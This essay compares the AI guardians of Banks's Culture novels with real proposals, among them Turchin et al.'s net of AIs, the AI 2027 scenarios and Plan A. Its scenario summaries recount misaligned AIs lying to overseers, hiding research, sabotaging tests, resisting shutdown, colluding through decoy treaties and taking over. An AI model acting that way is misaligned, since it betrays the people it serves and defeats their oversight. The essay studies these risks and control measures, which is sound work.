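Others renounce the Culture and join a civilisation that offers the ranks and rewards they want. They lose access to the Culture's technology, and Contact supervises their arrival so that they don't start with too great an advantage over the locals. Contact can also interfere later. A few of these people end up working for Contact, especially in Special Circumstances, which has more use for their ambitions than the rest of the Culture does.

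When someone wants to be an emperor, Contact limits what they can take with them and stays close enough to intervene, but doesn't try to change their ambition. This works because Contact's ships are much more powerful than anything a person can fly without an AI. It would stop working if a Mind agreed to join them, so the Culture's safety from would-be tyrants depends on the Minds' refusal to serve them.

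### Ships that carry the whole Culture

Contact's largest ships, the General Systems Vehicles (GSVs), are kilometres long and have millions of inhabitants. "All that the Culture knows, each GSV knows," Banks writes, and each can do anything that people or machines can do elsewhere in the Culture. He compares them to fragments of a hologram, each of which contains the whole picture.

If an enemy destroyed every ship but one, the Culture would survive, because the remaining ship could rebuild the rest. The Culture has no capital to occupy and no central computer to take over. A trick that worked on one Mind would not necessarily work on another. In *Matter* (2008), every Mind writes its own operating system, which makes it much harder for outsiders to seize control with a virus. A single guardian could also keep copies of itself in many places, but if they were identical, the same attack could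 defeat them all.

Each General Systems Vehicle carries all the Culture's knowledge, so anyone who captured one would get all of it at once. The Culture is well protected against the loss of a ship but much less so against the theft of one. Its main defence against theft is the Mind on board, which can fight its captors.

### A success in Azad

Special Circumstances does what the rest of the Culture would rather not do. Banks told Sawyer (1990) that the Culture's case for interfering in other societies was basically utilitarian. Diziet Sma, an agent in *Use of Weapons* (1990), defends interference more cautiously, saying that her side thinks it is right, and even thinks it can prove it, but can never be sure.

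In *The Player of Games*, the target is the Empire of Azad, a brutal state named after a game so complicated that people believe it mirrors life. About 12,000 players enter the main tournament every six years or so, and the winner becomes emperor. Players' moves express their politics, so the result seems to show whose ideas deserve to govern, but the game rewards the prejudices of the people already in charge.

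Special Circumstances sends a single board-game player against this empire. Gurgeh is famous, successful and bored. A drone called Mawhrin-Skel persuades him to cheat in a match, records it, and blackmails him into accepting the mission. He spends the two-year journey learning the game and then beats people who have studied it all their lives. In the final against the emperor, his style of play comes to reflect the Culture's values. The emperor, who is about to lose, has his men trap everyone in a burning castle and tries to kill Gurgeh. The emperor dies when Gurgeh's drone companion, Flere-Imsaho, deflects a shot from his own weapon. The empire collapses without further intervention, because its rulers' claim to power rested on a game that a novice had just won.

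The Minds of Special Circumstances decided on the plan without asking the people of Azad or holding a vote in the Culture. Gurgeh found out only afterwards that he had been a pawn, and he never learned that Flere-Imsaho and his blackmailer were the same drone. The plan took several years of his life and nearly killed him, and the emperor died. Ordinary Azadians presumably suffered too when their government collapsed, but Banks gives this little attention, which makes the success look less harmful than it may have been.

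The plan does have one strong defence, which comes from a commenter on the online essay *the culture novels as a dystopia*. The Minds could have crushed Azad by force, the commenter points out, but many more people would probably have died. Instead, Special Circumstances found the belief that held the empire together and disproved it in public.

### A disaster among the Chelgrians

*Look to Windward* (2000) deals with the consequences of a similar plan that failed. The Chelgrians, a species descended from predators, lived under a strict caste system. Contact watched them in secret, and its Minds decided that the castes were holding the society back, so they covertly helped create a movement for equality. The movement led to a civil war that killed billions of Chelgrians, and the Culture then admitted what it had done.

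The novel follows Major Quilan, a Chelgrian who lost his wife in the war. A priest recruits him to take revenge by destroying the Hub Mind of Masaq', an Orbital with billions of inhabitants. Quilan's memory of the mission returns only as he approaches his target, so that the Mind can't learn of it by reading his thoughts. But he carries the stored personality of a dead admiral who is secretly a spy for the Culture, and the Mind knows about the plot all along. The Mind has never got over fighting in the Idiran War, and at the end it and Quilan choose to die together.

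Once again Minds decided in secret, and this time no outsider learned the truth until after the war. The war killed billions of Chelgrians, and the people of Masaq', who had no part in the decision, came close to dying too. The Mind suspects that the aliens who helped Quilan may have been a group of warlike Culture Minds trying to shake their own society out of its complacency. If so, some of the guardians were willing to endanger their own people for what they saw as the people's good.

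The Culture does more to make amends than most secret services would. It confesses, and a later novel mentions something close to war reparations. But it keeps interfering, and it also sends an assassin after the priest and his closest accomplices. The killing of one of them, a hit man, disturbs Jacobs with its cruelty, partly because nobody else is there to be frightened by it.

The Minds seem to have made both decisions in much the same way. In each case they watched an unjust society, concluded that it should change, and set out to change it in secret. A Chelgrian who knew about Azad beforehand could reasonably have expected things to go well. Jacobs, in The New Atlantis, asks why such intelligent beings failed to foresee the civil war. He thinks either Banks was careless or a Mind that can run an Orbital still can't predict what people will do in a conflict, and he hopes it is the second.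 That would mean the Minds are good at managing people who speak their language and use their drugs, but much worse at managing anyone else.

Having many guardians didn't help the Chelgrians either. Nothing in the story suggests that other Minds tried to stop the plan. Guardians can correct one another's mistakes only if they recognize them as mistakes, and Minds that share a dislike of caste systems are likely to overlook the same risks.

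Banks told Roberts that the Culture had always needed proof, beyond its own word, that its actions were right on the whole, and that this proof had something to do with statistics. The novella *The State of the Art* shows how the Culture might gather those statistics. A Contact ship visits Earth in 1977, and Sma, a member of its crew, wants the Culture to step in. One of her colleagues recommends destroying the planet. The ship's Mind decides to leave Earth alone as a control group, so that the Culture can compare the worlds it helps with one that it doesn't. This is a serious way to test a policy, though it leaves Earth without help. But a good average doesn't help the Chelgrians, and the Minds choose the cases, collect the figures and judge the results themselves.

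### Why the Minds stay kind

A society of guardians is safe for people only if the guardians have reliable reasons to protect them. In his essay, Banks says that other AIs design the Culture's AIs within very broad limits, to want to live, experience and understand things, and to find their own thinking rewarding. Kindness isn't on this list, so it has to come from somewhere else.

One possible source is curiosity. Banks thinks that any self-respecting AI would hate a uniform, fully understood universe, and that other AIs would find a machine bent on filling the universe with copies of itself mad and, worse, boring. Minds with such tastes have a reason to keep humans around, along with everything else that is strange and varied. But finding something interesting, as one might a war, isn't the same as caring about it. Banks had made this point to Sawyer when he quoted the old curse about living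 in interesting times, which he said were good to read about "but hell to live through".

Another reason is that the Minds have nothing to resent. The Culture gives dull work to machines too simple to be conscious, and a conscious AI supervises only as much as it enjoys. This removes a motive for revolt, but a being without grievances might still not care what happens to its neighbours.

The third reason is inheritance. Fetlińska (2018), in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks’s Culture Series*, cites a passage in *Look to Windward* which explains that AIs reflect the character of the civilisation that made them. People building something cleverer than themselves do not want it to hate them, so they put some of their own values into it. Fetlińska adds that the Minds have strong emotions, and she thinks they sympathise with humans because of what the two have in common. In the short story "Descendant",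 for example, an intelligent spacesuit carries its dead owner's body for thirty-four days, although it would travel faster without it. When somebody asks why, it says it was sentiment.

Banks's other superintelligences help to decide between these explanations. Some civilisations in the novels have tried to build "perfect" AIs with none of their makers' values. These AIs Sublime almost at once, leaving the material universe for good. They aren't hostile, but they protect nobody. The immensely powerful visitor in *Excession* doesn't protect anyone either, since it is only passing through. *the culture novels as a dystopia* objects that the books sometimes suggest Minds are too intelligent to be anything but good, yet contain plenty of superintelligences outside the Culture that don't share its values. High intelligence therefore can't be what makes the Minds kind.

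Curiosity isn't a much better explanation, because Banks never says the perfect AIs lacked it, and if they had it, it didn't keep them in the galaxy. Inheritance fits the stories best, because it explains both why the Culture's Minds stay and why the perfect AIs leave. Banks told Roberts that the Culture puts off Subliming to make the physical universe a better place, and that Subliming is ultimately selfish. The Minds seem to have absorbed that view from the civilisation that produced them.

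If this is right, a cruel civilisation would tend to build cruel guardians. Banks suspected that humans were too stupid and aggressive ever to become like the Culture, but he also hoped that they might invent AIs "smarter and more decent than we are". If guardians take after their makers, it isn't clear where the extra decency would come from. Perhaps the makers could pass on what they admire instead of how they behave, though Banks offers no method for doing so. Yudkowsky had roughly this idea in 2004, when he proposed building an AI around the people humans wish they were.

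A large society of Minds has another protection because each Mind cares what the others think of it. Most Minds shun the one known to read people's thoughts without permission, much as human hosts stop inviting a rude guest. This pressure can work even if a few guardians are bad, as long as most are good, but it can't restrain a single guardian, which has no peers to disapprove of it.

### AIs as police

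Some AI researchers have proposed a version of this for the real world. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) distinguishes local solutions, which make one AI safe, from global solutions, which ensure that no AI anywhere on Earth is dangerous. A company that aligned its own model perfectly would have only a local solution, since another company's model could still cause a catastrophe. The paper sorts global solutions into four groups, mainly by how many AIs there would eventually be.

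| Group | How it would prevent a dangerous AI | Main difficulty, according to Turchin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | A worldwide ban, or control of something scarce such as chip factories | Enforcement needs something like a world government, and people lose the benefits of AI |
| One AI | The first superintelligence, or an AI Nanny, stops all the others | Other countries may treat the attempt as an act of war |
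| Net of AIs as police | Many AIs watch and restrain one another | The net may break down into war or end in a dictatorship |
| Humans inside AI | People join with machines, or AIs are built from models of human minds | Most of the technology is far off, and a stronger AI that doesn't need humans may appear inside the system |

One objection to a single AI guardian is a good argument for having several. If a country builds a machine to prevent every other country from building one, its rivals have a reason to attack before the machine is ready, perhaps with nuclear weapons. The builders' good intentions wouldn't help much, because the rivals couldn't be sure of them. A network of AIs could grow out of existing projects without anyone having to take over the world first.

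The net protects people in two ways. The AIs in it are together much more intelligent than any one of them, so they can stop a member that turns rogue. Turchin and colleagues compare this to the immune system, which keeps a single cancerous cell from growing without limit. The AIs also have different goals, so a mistake in one AI's values doesn't decide everybody's future. The result would be a world the researchers call a "Multipolar Singleton", in which many powers negotiate and trade so successfully that they can act together when they have to.

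Having many guardians works only if there are many superhuman AIs with a variety of final goals. Each must gain from cooperating, and they need a peaceful way to settle disputes. They must also think it worthwhile to run a joint police force against AIs that improve themselves without limit. The size of space helps, since AIs with enormous ambitions could set off in different directions without getting in one another's way. Banks could simply write these conditions into the Culture, but in reality somebody would have to bring them about, probably while the AIs were still new.

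How AIs would treat one another depends heavily on how many there are. Two might settle into something like the Cold War, and a few dozen might behave like today's countries. Turchin and colleagues also imagine thousands or billions of AIs that treat one another roughly as people do, but in that case no single AI would be much cleverer than a human. The Culture doesn't fit any of these cases, because it has millions of ships whose Minds are far more intelligent than humans.

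The number of superintelligent AIs will depend mostly on how fast AIs improve. If the first one to reach superintelligence leaves the rest behind within days, there will be no net of AIs. If progress is slower, several may arrive at about the same time. This has happened with other inventions, as in 1876, when two inventors filed the first patent applications for the telephone within three hours of each other. Turchin and colleagues estimated in 2019 that around a hundred teams were working on AI, with about ten large companies doing most of the research, and thought this might already be enough for several to break through together.

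They suggest that if every team shared its ideas, data and results, this could keep any one team from getting far ahead. The others would also notice if a team went quiet. In 1939, German physicists stopped publishing papers on uranium, which hinted that they were working on a bomb. An AI that left the net to improve itself in secret would face opponents that were collectively more intelligent, at least for a while.

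Openness also helps anyone who wants to misuse the results. Bostrom has argued that it could speed up dangerous research, and he found in a separate analysis that the risk falls when fewer teams compete. More teams also mean more careless ones. AIs that police one another could also act too late to stop one of them from building a deadly virus, or a nuclear bomb designed to spread as much radioactive cobalt as possible. Turchin and colleagues answer that many AIs would probably watch one another closely enough to prevent this. Their answer would be more convincing for the Culture, whose people live all over the galaxy and could not all be killed in a single attack, than for Earth, where the AI police would have to succeed every time.

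### Whether many guardians would become one

AIs can police one another only if they are good at making and keeping agreements. AIs with this skill could also make agreements at humanity's expense. Turchin and colleagues list a merger between cooperative AIs as one way the world could end up with a single AI, and they don't claim to know whether a net of AIs would be stable.

Guardians could merge without anything that looked like a coup. Two AIs that spend a lot of effort watching each other might both do better by building a joint successor that pursues a mixture of their goals. The rivals in *AI 2027* do something like this when they design Consensus-1 together. Guardians could also remain separate but quietly agree not to report one another. In either case, people might notice only that their guardians had stopped disagreeing, and they would probably welcome the change.

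The usual reply is that a conspiracy gets harder as the number of guardians grows, because the plotters have to deceive or win over all the others. In Banks's *Excession*, for example, some Minds secretly provoke a war and others work to stop them. A guardian also has less reason to join a plot if its goals differ from the plotters' goals. Turchin and colleagues add that the AIs should be able to see what the others are doing. This would make secret deals between AIs harder, though humans might not understand what they saw.

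But the differences that prevent collusion can also be dangerous. Turchin and colleagues concede that some AIs in a varied net may have goals that are bad for humans. If people allow only guardians with goals they approve of, the guardians will be more alike, so colluding will be easier for them and they may share hidden flaws. The Culture is close to this case. Its Minds differ a great deal in temperament but much less in their basic values, and the Chelgrians had no Mind on their side.

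A merger wouldn't necessarily be a catastrophe. If most of the guardians cared about people, their joint successor probably would too. People would mainly lose the ability to take a disagreement to another guardian. When the Culture voted for war, the Peace faction could leave because some of the Minds agreed and went with it.

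## The case for guardians built and bound by treaty

A country that builds a guardian alone gives its rivals a reason to attack, and a treaty could remove that reason. If rival states design one guardian together, watch each other install it and have it enforce their agreement, none of them has to rely on the others' goodwill.

Two scenarios from the AI Futures Project develop this idea in detail. In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, two superintelligences negotiate the treaty and design its enforcer, and people mostly approve what the machines have written. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, governments make the deal and police it themselves for about ten years before handing part of the job to AI.

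### From Safer-1 to Safer-4

In *AI 2027*, America needs a superintelligence on its side before it can bargain through one. When the two endings split, the leading American company, OpenBrain, has a misaligned model called Agent-4. Researchers cut off the shared memory its copies use to communicate, ask isolated copies the same questions, and catch them telling contradictory lies. Agent-4 has been hiding research it wanted to use to make the next AI loyal to itself. OpenBrain shuts it down and goes back to an older design.

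Safer-1 is deliberately less capable than Agent-4. It has to reason in written English, which people can read, and it speeds up AI research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, because its training was much the same, but it can't plot much without somebody noticing. Researchers then train one model after another, read each one's reasoning to see which of the intended principles have taken hold, and adjust the training until they get Safer-2, which is both readable and aligned. Safer-3 is far more capable, and although people can no longer follow its reasoning, Safer-2 can. In April 2028, Safer-3 designs Safer-4, which is superintelligent.

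Each AI in this chain checks the one after it, so people rely on their own reading of an AI's thoughts only at the beginning. But a mistake in one link can pass to all the later ones, and by Safer-4 the AIs have written most of the safety case, the argument that the system is safe. The whole chain takes about six months. The AI Futures Project itself says the ending makes optimistic technical assumptions about alignment. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a response from a research institute that opposes building superintelligence any time soon, calls some of its events "wildly optimistic miracles".

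Meanwhile the President forces OpenBrain's main American competitors to sell it most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's total from 20 to 50 per cent. Control of the AI passes to an enlarged Oversight Committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. Several members have thought about taking over the world, and all of them know that another member might try. They therefore agree that only the full committee can approve changes to the AI's principles, and that every member can read everyone else's conversations with it.

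This arrangement is already a small treaty. People who don't trust one another share control of a dangerous machine, and each can check that the others aren't using it to plot. It protects the members from each other but does much less for the public, who can't read the records.

### A bargain behind China's back

By December 2027 China wants both sides to slow down, because OpenBrain has five times as much computing power as the Chinese company DeepCent. Diplomats discuss a halt, a joint research project and an international regulator. Engineers on both sides think they could verify a deal, but neither government is convinced, and neither wants to look as if it has given in. The governments do nothing. The AI Futures Project describes four ways they could have checked on each other.

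| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies | Spies, hackers and satellites look for large training runs | The other country may hide a run on a very secure server |
| Switching chips off | Inspectors confirm that the chips aren't running | Very expensive, and small hidden clusters matter more as time passes |
| Monitors built into the hardware | A sealed device reports what each chip is doing | Each side must let the other help design, install and inspect the devices |
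| AI lie detectors | Each side asks the other's officials whether they are cheating | Politicians don't want lie detectors in wide use, and earlier ones worked badly |

All four methods can reveal cheating, but none can stop it. Governments would still have to do that, possibly by going to war.

By June 2028 AIs are in effect running the negotiations on both sides. American diplomats warn the Chinese that China's new model, DeepCent-2, is probably misaligned, and offer a set of tests that Safer-4 has designed. The Chinese run the tests using older models, which report that DeepCent-2 is aligned. The Americans suggest that DeepCent-2 may have sabotaged the tests, since it has been running security in China's data centres, but they make no further progress.

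A month later DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4 and offers to betray China. The two AIs quickly reach a deal. Safer-4 and America are stronger, so Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 cares little about Earth and lets Safer-4 do almost anything it wants there. For a few per cent more of space, it would even let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government with an American puppet.

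The AIs then write a decoy treaty for the public, which gives both countries almost everything they want. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy. The White House could hardly convince China of the truth even if it wanted to, because China wouldn't trust an American lie detector and DeepCent-2 could have tampered with a Chinese one.

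### Why most of the chips are enough

The two superintelligences design chips that can run only Consensus-1, the AI that enforces both treaties, and factories in both countries switch to making them. Each country replaces its old chips in stages, under international monitoring, so that both finish at about the same time.

The countries don't need to find every old chip. A country that broke the deal after replacing 30 per cent of its chips would have to fight that 30 per cent of its own infrastructure and all of its rival's at once. Later, when most of its chips run Consensus-1, a country that openly broke the treaty would have to win a civil war before it could attack anyone else. A secret data centre is also risky, because the country's own machines have a duty to find and expose it. The countries can also replace their most important chips first, which makes cheating risky early on.

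This is probably the best idea in the scenario. It lets two enemies install a guardian without leaving either one defenceless at any point, and without first searching the whole world for hidden chips. The guardian also starts with a large part of the world's computing power, so a rogue AI running on a few hidden chips would be badly outmatched.

But if the treaty turns out to contain a mistake, people can't simply load a better AI, because the chips that prevent cheating won't run one. The method also assumes that somebody has already solved alignment. The AI Futures Project says that if people can align a superintelligence to a company's principles, they can align it to a treaty, but that neither is possible today.

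In the scenario's other ending, much the same procedure goes wrong. America and China again replace their AIs with a jointly designed Consensus-1, which is supposed to help both nations flourish. But the two AIs that design it are misaligned and build it to serve themselves. It cures most diseases and ends poverty, and people trust it more every week. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. People watching the chips being replaced would have had no easy way to tell which version of Consensus-1 they were getting.

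### Peace, then a coup

In the hopeful ending, the treaty helps the Vice President, who had been far behind in the polls, win the 2028 presidential election easily. The Oversight Committee lets both parties use superhuman AI on mostly equal terms, partly out of principle and partly because members might go to the press if it didn't. Over the next few years, poverty disappears. The government runs a superintelligent surveillance system "which some would call dystopian", although it mostly limits itself to real crime. The government's AI is also good enough at public relations to soften much of the dissent.

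In about 2030 pro-democracy protests spread through China, and the government's own AI systems sabotage its efforts to suppress them. Drones help carry out a bloodless coup, which is followed by democratic elections. The American and Chinese superintelligences had been planning this for years. Something similar happens in other countries, and nations join a federal world government that is called the United Nations but that America obviously controls.

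China's leaders accepted a treaty that they thought would protect them, and it led to the outcome they feared most. Consensus-1 showed no sign of malfunctioning and presumably enforced the real treaty, which the leaders had never seen. Even a perfectly reliable enforcer can't help a country whose negotiator has betrayed it, and both negotiators in this story are far more intelligent than the people they represent.

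The scenario leaves open who ultimately governs. The Oversight Committee might give up its power to Congress and eventually to the public, or it might keep it indefinitely. The AI Futures Project doesn't recommend this ending or endorse many of the choices in it. It is the group's best guess at how people might muddle through, which would take luck and virtuous people winning power struggles.

### More than two AIs at the table

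A 2026 variant of *AI 2027*, developed with the original team, changes two starting assumptions. OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists when OpenBrain tries to shut it down. By then, Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and has formed an alliance with DeepCent's model, Deep-2. It then publishes its weights and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries, telling them that America shut it down because it refused to be a tool for American dominance.

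America first tries to contain Agent-4 without a treaty. It threatens trade restrictions against any government that uses Agent-4, and sets aside 15 per cent of its AI computing power for countries that let American auditors search their large data centres for Agent-4's "fingerprint". Many countries agree, but more than a dozen refuse, including India, Brazil and Russia. They would rather run an AI on their own machines, even one they don't fully trust, than depend on an American one. This is a serious problem for any guardian that one country controls, because countries outside the arrangement have a reason to shelter the AI it is hunting.

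By December 2027, Agent-4 and Deep-2 have some control over weapons in many countries and are helping terrorists prepare viruses. They estimate their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent, so they offer a deal to Elara-3, an aligned American AI. Deep-2 will get half of space, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 and its human allies the remaining quarter. Elara-3 accepts less than its strength would justify because it wants to avoid a war that would kill a great many people. The other two AIs don't share this concern, which gives them an advantage in bargaining.

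The three AIs design a Consensus-1 of their own, but making enough chips for it will take nearly a year. Until then, people have to enforce the deal by cruder methods. Countries shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast cables between the remaining chips so nobody can train a new model. Foreign inspectors stay in the data centres, and intelligence agencies try to keep hidden computing power below 5 per cent of the total. America also needs a huge surveillance effort to make sure Agent-4 isn't building up its stock of biological weapons. The economy is in disarray for months. By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 is running on most of the world's AI chips, and a speed limit on AI development replaces the ban.

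This Consensus-1 keeps the peace but leaves the rogue AIs in place. It guarantees them three-quarters of space, and it would have to defend their share against humans as firmly as it defends the human share against them. A guardian that enforces a treaty protects everyone who signed it, including parties that secured their place in the treaty by threatening everyone else.

### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published the plan it recommends, calling it "the least bad plan we currently know of". In the project's scenario, the plan delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

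The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and some of the new scenario, explains the scenario's rules in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). America makes only good decisions, while every other country follows its own interests and cheats when that would benefit it. China accepts the deal because it also fears moving too fast and because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it.

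The deal assumes that both sides will cheat if they can. America and China first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because few companies design them and few factories can make them. They then use sales records to trace existing chips, and move them into licensed data centres where each country's auditors can see what the other is doing. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready. By the plan's estimate, the two countries could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

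Each country might use the missing 1.5 per cent to train a dangerous AI in secret. The authors calculate that this would take more than ten years to produce an intelligence explosion, in which AIs build better AIs in rapid succession. That sets one time limit on the plan. Arms treaties also tend not to last. The nuclear treaties between America and Russia held for a few decades, but the 2015 deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous AI, neither side can check what the other is doing. Alexander concludes that the countries have to get what they want from the deal within a decade or two.

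From the early 2030s, the companies train better AIs as fast as is safe, under a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise together. In the middle of the decade, they pause once the AIs are about as capable as the best human experts, and set billions of these AIs to work on alignment and other problems. This would hardly feel like a pause to most people. Rodriguez and Cox report that the economy would roughly double every year and that only 8 per cent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s.

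Growth this fast could start another arms race. If America grew by 150 per cent a year and China by 100 per cent, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese one would rise ninefold in ten years. The countries therefore agree to keep AI-driven growth inside special economic zones that all of them can monitor. The zones also make it harder for anyone to use the tools for curing cancer to make a biological weapon.

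The plan also calls for companies to publish their AI research. *AI 2040 transparency plan* lists several alternatives, including publishing with redactions, keeping algorithms secret and banning large-scale AI research altogether. Full openness gives the public the best information for judging whether a new AI is safe, but it means abandoning any attempt to keep algorithms from foreign spies. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as basically an arms control deal that gives both countries time to become confident in their systems without worrying that the other is cutting corners.

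### Who does the policing

Plan A has no guardian until 2040. Human governments enforce the deal, backed by the threat that either country can destroy the other's computing power if it is willing to lose its own. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique that welcomes the open research, objects that the plan covers monitoring and deterrence in detail but has no decision procedures. This gap matters because if some chips go missing, for example, somebody has to decide whether it was a clerical error or a secret project, and a wrong decision could end with both countries bombing each other's data centres.

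Inside the data centres, AIs do much of the day-to-day policing. The companies don't assume that these AIs are aligned, so AIs from other companies and countries watch everything they do and report anything suspicious to humans. The network connections are so slow that copying an AI's weights out would take decades, and guards search people for storage devices on their way in and out. If an AI escapes, people are ready to trade with it instead of treating it purely as an enemy. This arrangement resembles the net of AIs that Turchin and colleagues described, except that here people keep the AIs locked up and deliberately stop them from becoming superintelligent. According to Astral Codex Ten, none of these precautions would hold a true superintelligence.

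Around 2040, if people are very sure that the AIs are fully aligned, they give the AIs what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. The President and the Chinese leader keep control of day-to-day policy, but an aligned AI controls the nuclear missiles. If somebody attempts a coup and orders a launch for no reason, the AI refuses. The reasoning is that once AIs are safe, the main remaining danger comes from people, who can break treaties, seize power or start wars.

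Plan A also ends with a guardian. It differs from Consensus-1 mainly in timing, because people get years to study AIs of roughly human ability before giving any of them power over governments. In the scenario, the AIs become superintelligent straight after the handover, but this is partly to keep the story moving, and Alexander would let them wait until 2100 if they needed that long to be sure it was safe.

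The line between sovereignty and policy may be hard to draw in practice. An order to launch missiles for no reason is an easy case, but an order to take the missiles back from the AI is harder, because an elected president could call it policy and the AI could see it as the start of a coup. Whoever settles such cases has the final authority, and after the handover that would probably be the AI. Rodriguez and Cox say that the decade before superintelligence is meant to keep "the whole thing reversible", but it could well stop being reversible at the handover.

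Countries may also give their AIs different values and leave the AIs to settle the conflicts through bargaining that Alexander expects people won't be able to understand. Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 divided up space this way. This time no AI should be betraying its own country, so each country's interests should be represented, but people would still have to take the result on trust.

The epilogue deals with the settlement of space, where the rules include bans on slavery and torture. The plan suggests that it may take a superintelligence to work out exactly what those words cover. It says little about who would enforce the bans in distant galaxies, but it could hardly be anyone except the AIs. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said that by then people should mostly be handing decisions over to AIs, which might be good enough at philosophy to solve nearly all the remaining problems.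 It conceded that making them that good may be very difficult, and said it wished it had thought about this more carefully.

### An algorithm that needs no data centre

Plan A controls large clusters of chips but lets ideas circulate freely. One reader of the announcement thought this was a fatal weakness, because researchers might publish a learning algorithm efficient enough to make an AI superhuman on modest hardware. The reader quoted Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who expects that once such a method is known, tens of thousands of groups around the world could build a superintelligence from scratch. Auditors in the big data centres would miss this work because it would be happening elsewhere.

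The reader wanted governments to treat AI research somewhat as they treat work on nuclear weapons. Only people with a security clearance would learn about advanced methods, and sharing them would be a serious crime. China and the United States would permanently station officials in each other's laboratories. This would slow research drastically, which the reader saw as most of the benefit. Free publication has greatly sped up AI. Google, for example, published the transformer, the design that OpenAI and Anthropic depended on for their success.

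To address this problem, the countries in Plan A try to get most of their progress from larger training runs instead of better algorithms, and steer companies towards improvements that are hard to copy. Companies also have less reason to look for new methods if they can't keep them to themselves. But Plan A acknowledges that algorithms are very hard to contain, and that a published breakthrough would go straight to any secret project. *Additional research for Plan A* says the team still has "substantial uncertainty" about such projects, and that its members had different intuitions about them.

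In its reply to the reader, the AI Futures Project agreed that restricting research would have some benefits. But it argued that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks and the arguments that a system is safe, and would also have the usual harms of limits on speech. It was open to a stricter version if there was enough political will and somebody found a way to reduce these harms.

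Another participant pointed out a problem with the stricter version. If American and Chinese officials sit in each other's laboratories, both governments will learn of an efficient algorithm as soon as anyone finds it. Each could then run superintelligences in secret, and neither would have any way to know under the treaty. The first reader admitted that human extinction would probably still follow within a few years, and defended secrecy mainly as a way to buy time. That claim is weaker than the original, but it is still a reason to keep such an algorithm from thousands of other groups.

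Much depends on how likely such a breakthrough is. Many past improvements in algorithms have mainly helped people with a lot of computing power. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments that compared the transformer with an older design, the LSTM. Switching to the transformer was equivalent to having 6 times the computing power in a small training run of about 10¹⁵ operations, and 28 times in a run 100 times larger. If future improvements follow this pattern, they will help a hidden cluster less than the audited data centres. But this evidence comes from one line of development, and the reader was worried about a method outside it.

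The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Alexander also thinks the treaty becomes unworkable once dangerous AI needs only ordinary hardware, but he expects people to have trustworthy AIs by then. If superintelligence that runs on ordinary hardware arrives in 2045, those AIs will be available to deal with it, although they might have to watch a very large number of computers. If it arrives in 2033, the world will have auditors in its data centres but nothing that can stop a superintelligence running elsewhere.

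The AI Futures Project also describes Plan S, a stricter alternative that would freeze AI capabilities for much longer, and says it might be better than Plan A. A long freeze would leave more time for alignment research. It would also make secret projects more dangerous, because a hidden cluster that would fall further behind every year under Plan A could slowly overtake the rest of the world during a freeze.

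## The case against being protected by machines

Opponents of AI guardians worry that one might malfunction, but several of their arguments would apply even to a guardian that did exactly what its makers wanted. These opponents ask what life would be like for people who are safe only because a much more powerful machine protects them, and how those people could ever change their minds about this protection.

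### Nobody left outside

Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form, but he also lists what people would lose. Today a state that stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system tends to fall behind its competitors. Other states may invade or intervene, and some of its people may leave. Inventions from elsewhere eventually reach it, and the example of better-run societies can inspire reform or revolution. East Germany faced several of these pressures at once. It lost so many people to the West that it built a wall in 1961 to keep the rest in, and even then most could see on West German television how their neighbours lived.

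A bad singleton would escape all these pressures, because it would have no competitors and its people would have nowhere else to go. Bostrom adds that a singleton might stay in power forever if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it stop every internal challenge. He also warns, as Turchin and colleagues do, that trying to create one by force could be dangerous.

His own answer is that a good singleton could deliberately keep many different societies going inside it, as Tegmark's benevolent dictator does with its sectors. This would help when people have bad ideas about how to live, since a badly run sector would lose residents to the others, but not if the guardian itself were bad, because the sectors exist only as long as it allows them.

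A better answer from defenders of guardians is that the pressures on Bostrom's list work only if a failure leaves somebody unaffected. Rival states can outcompete a stagnant dictatorship, but they can't undo an engineered plague that has already killed their own people. Weapons like that already expose all of humanity to a single failure, even without a guardian. Bostrom's list is still a good reason to put off creating a permanent guardian for as long as is safe, since the old checks work in the meantime.

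### An extra lion

Yudkowsky's objection to the Culture, in *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), begins with C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, in which four children help the lion Aslan overthrow a witch. Yudkowsky points out that Aslan raises an army before the children arrive and defeats the witch himself. The children contribute little, and the plot would make more sense without Aslan.

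Yudkowsky thinks the Minds take over the role of main character from the people of the Culture. He asks readers to imagine having the same health, wealth and freedom without the Minds. He then imagines an opponent protesting that nobody could remove the Minds and keep the wealth, and replies that the opponent has just called the Minds a necessary evil.

The Culture's many difficult games have no lasting consequences. When people want something, they ask a Mind how to get it, and the Mind helps them instead of leaving them to work it out. People don't become more intelligent as they age, and they generally choose to die after about four hundred years. In *Consider Phlebas* (1987), the first Culture novel, Banks writes that the only justification for this easy life is the good the Culture does for other civilisations. Yudkowsky, who writes that "the humans need to be needed", considers this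 justification weak because the Culture could run out of people to rescue, and the Minds could rescue them better and faster without human help.

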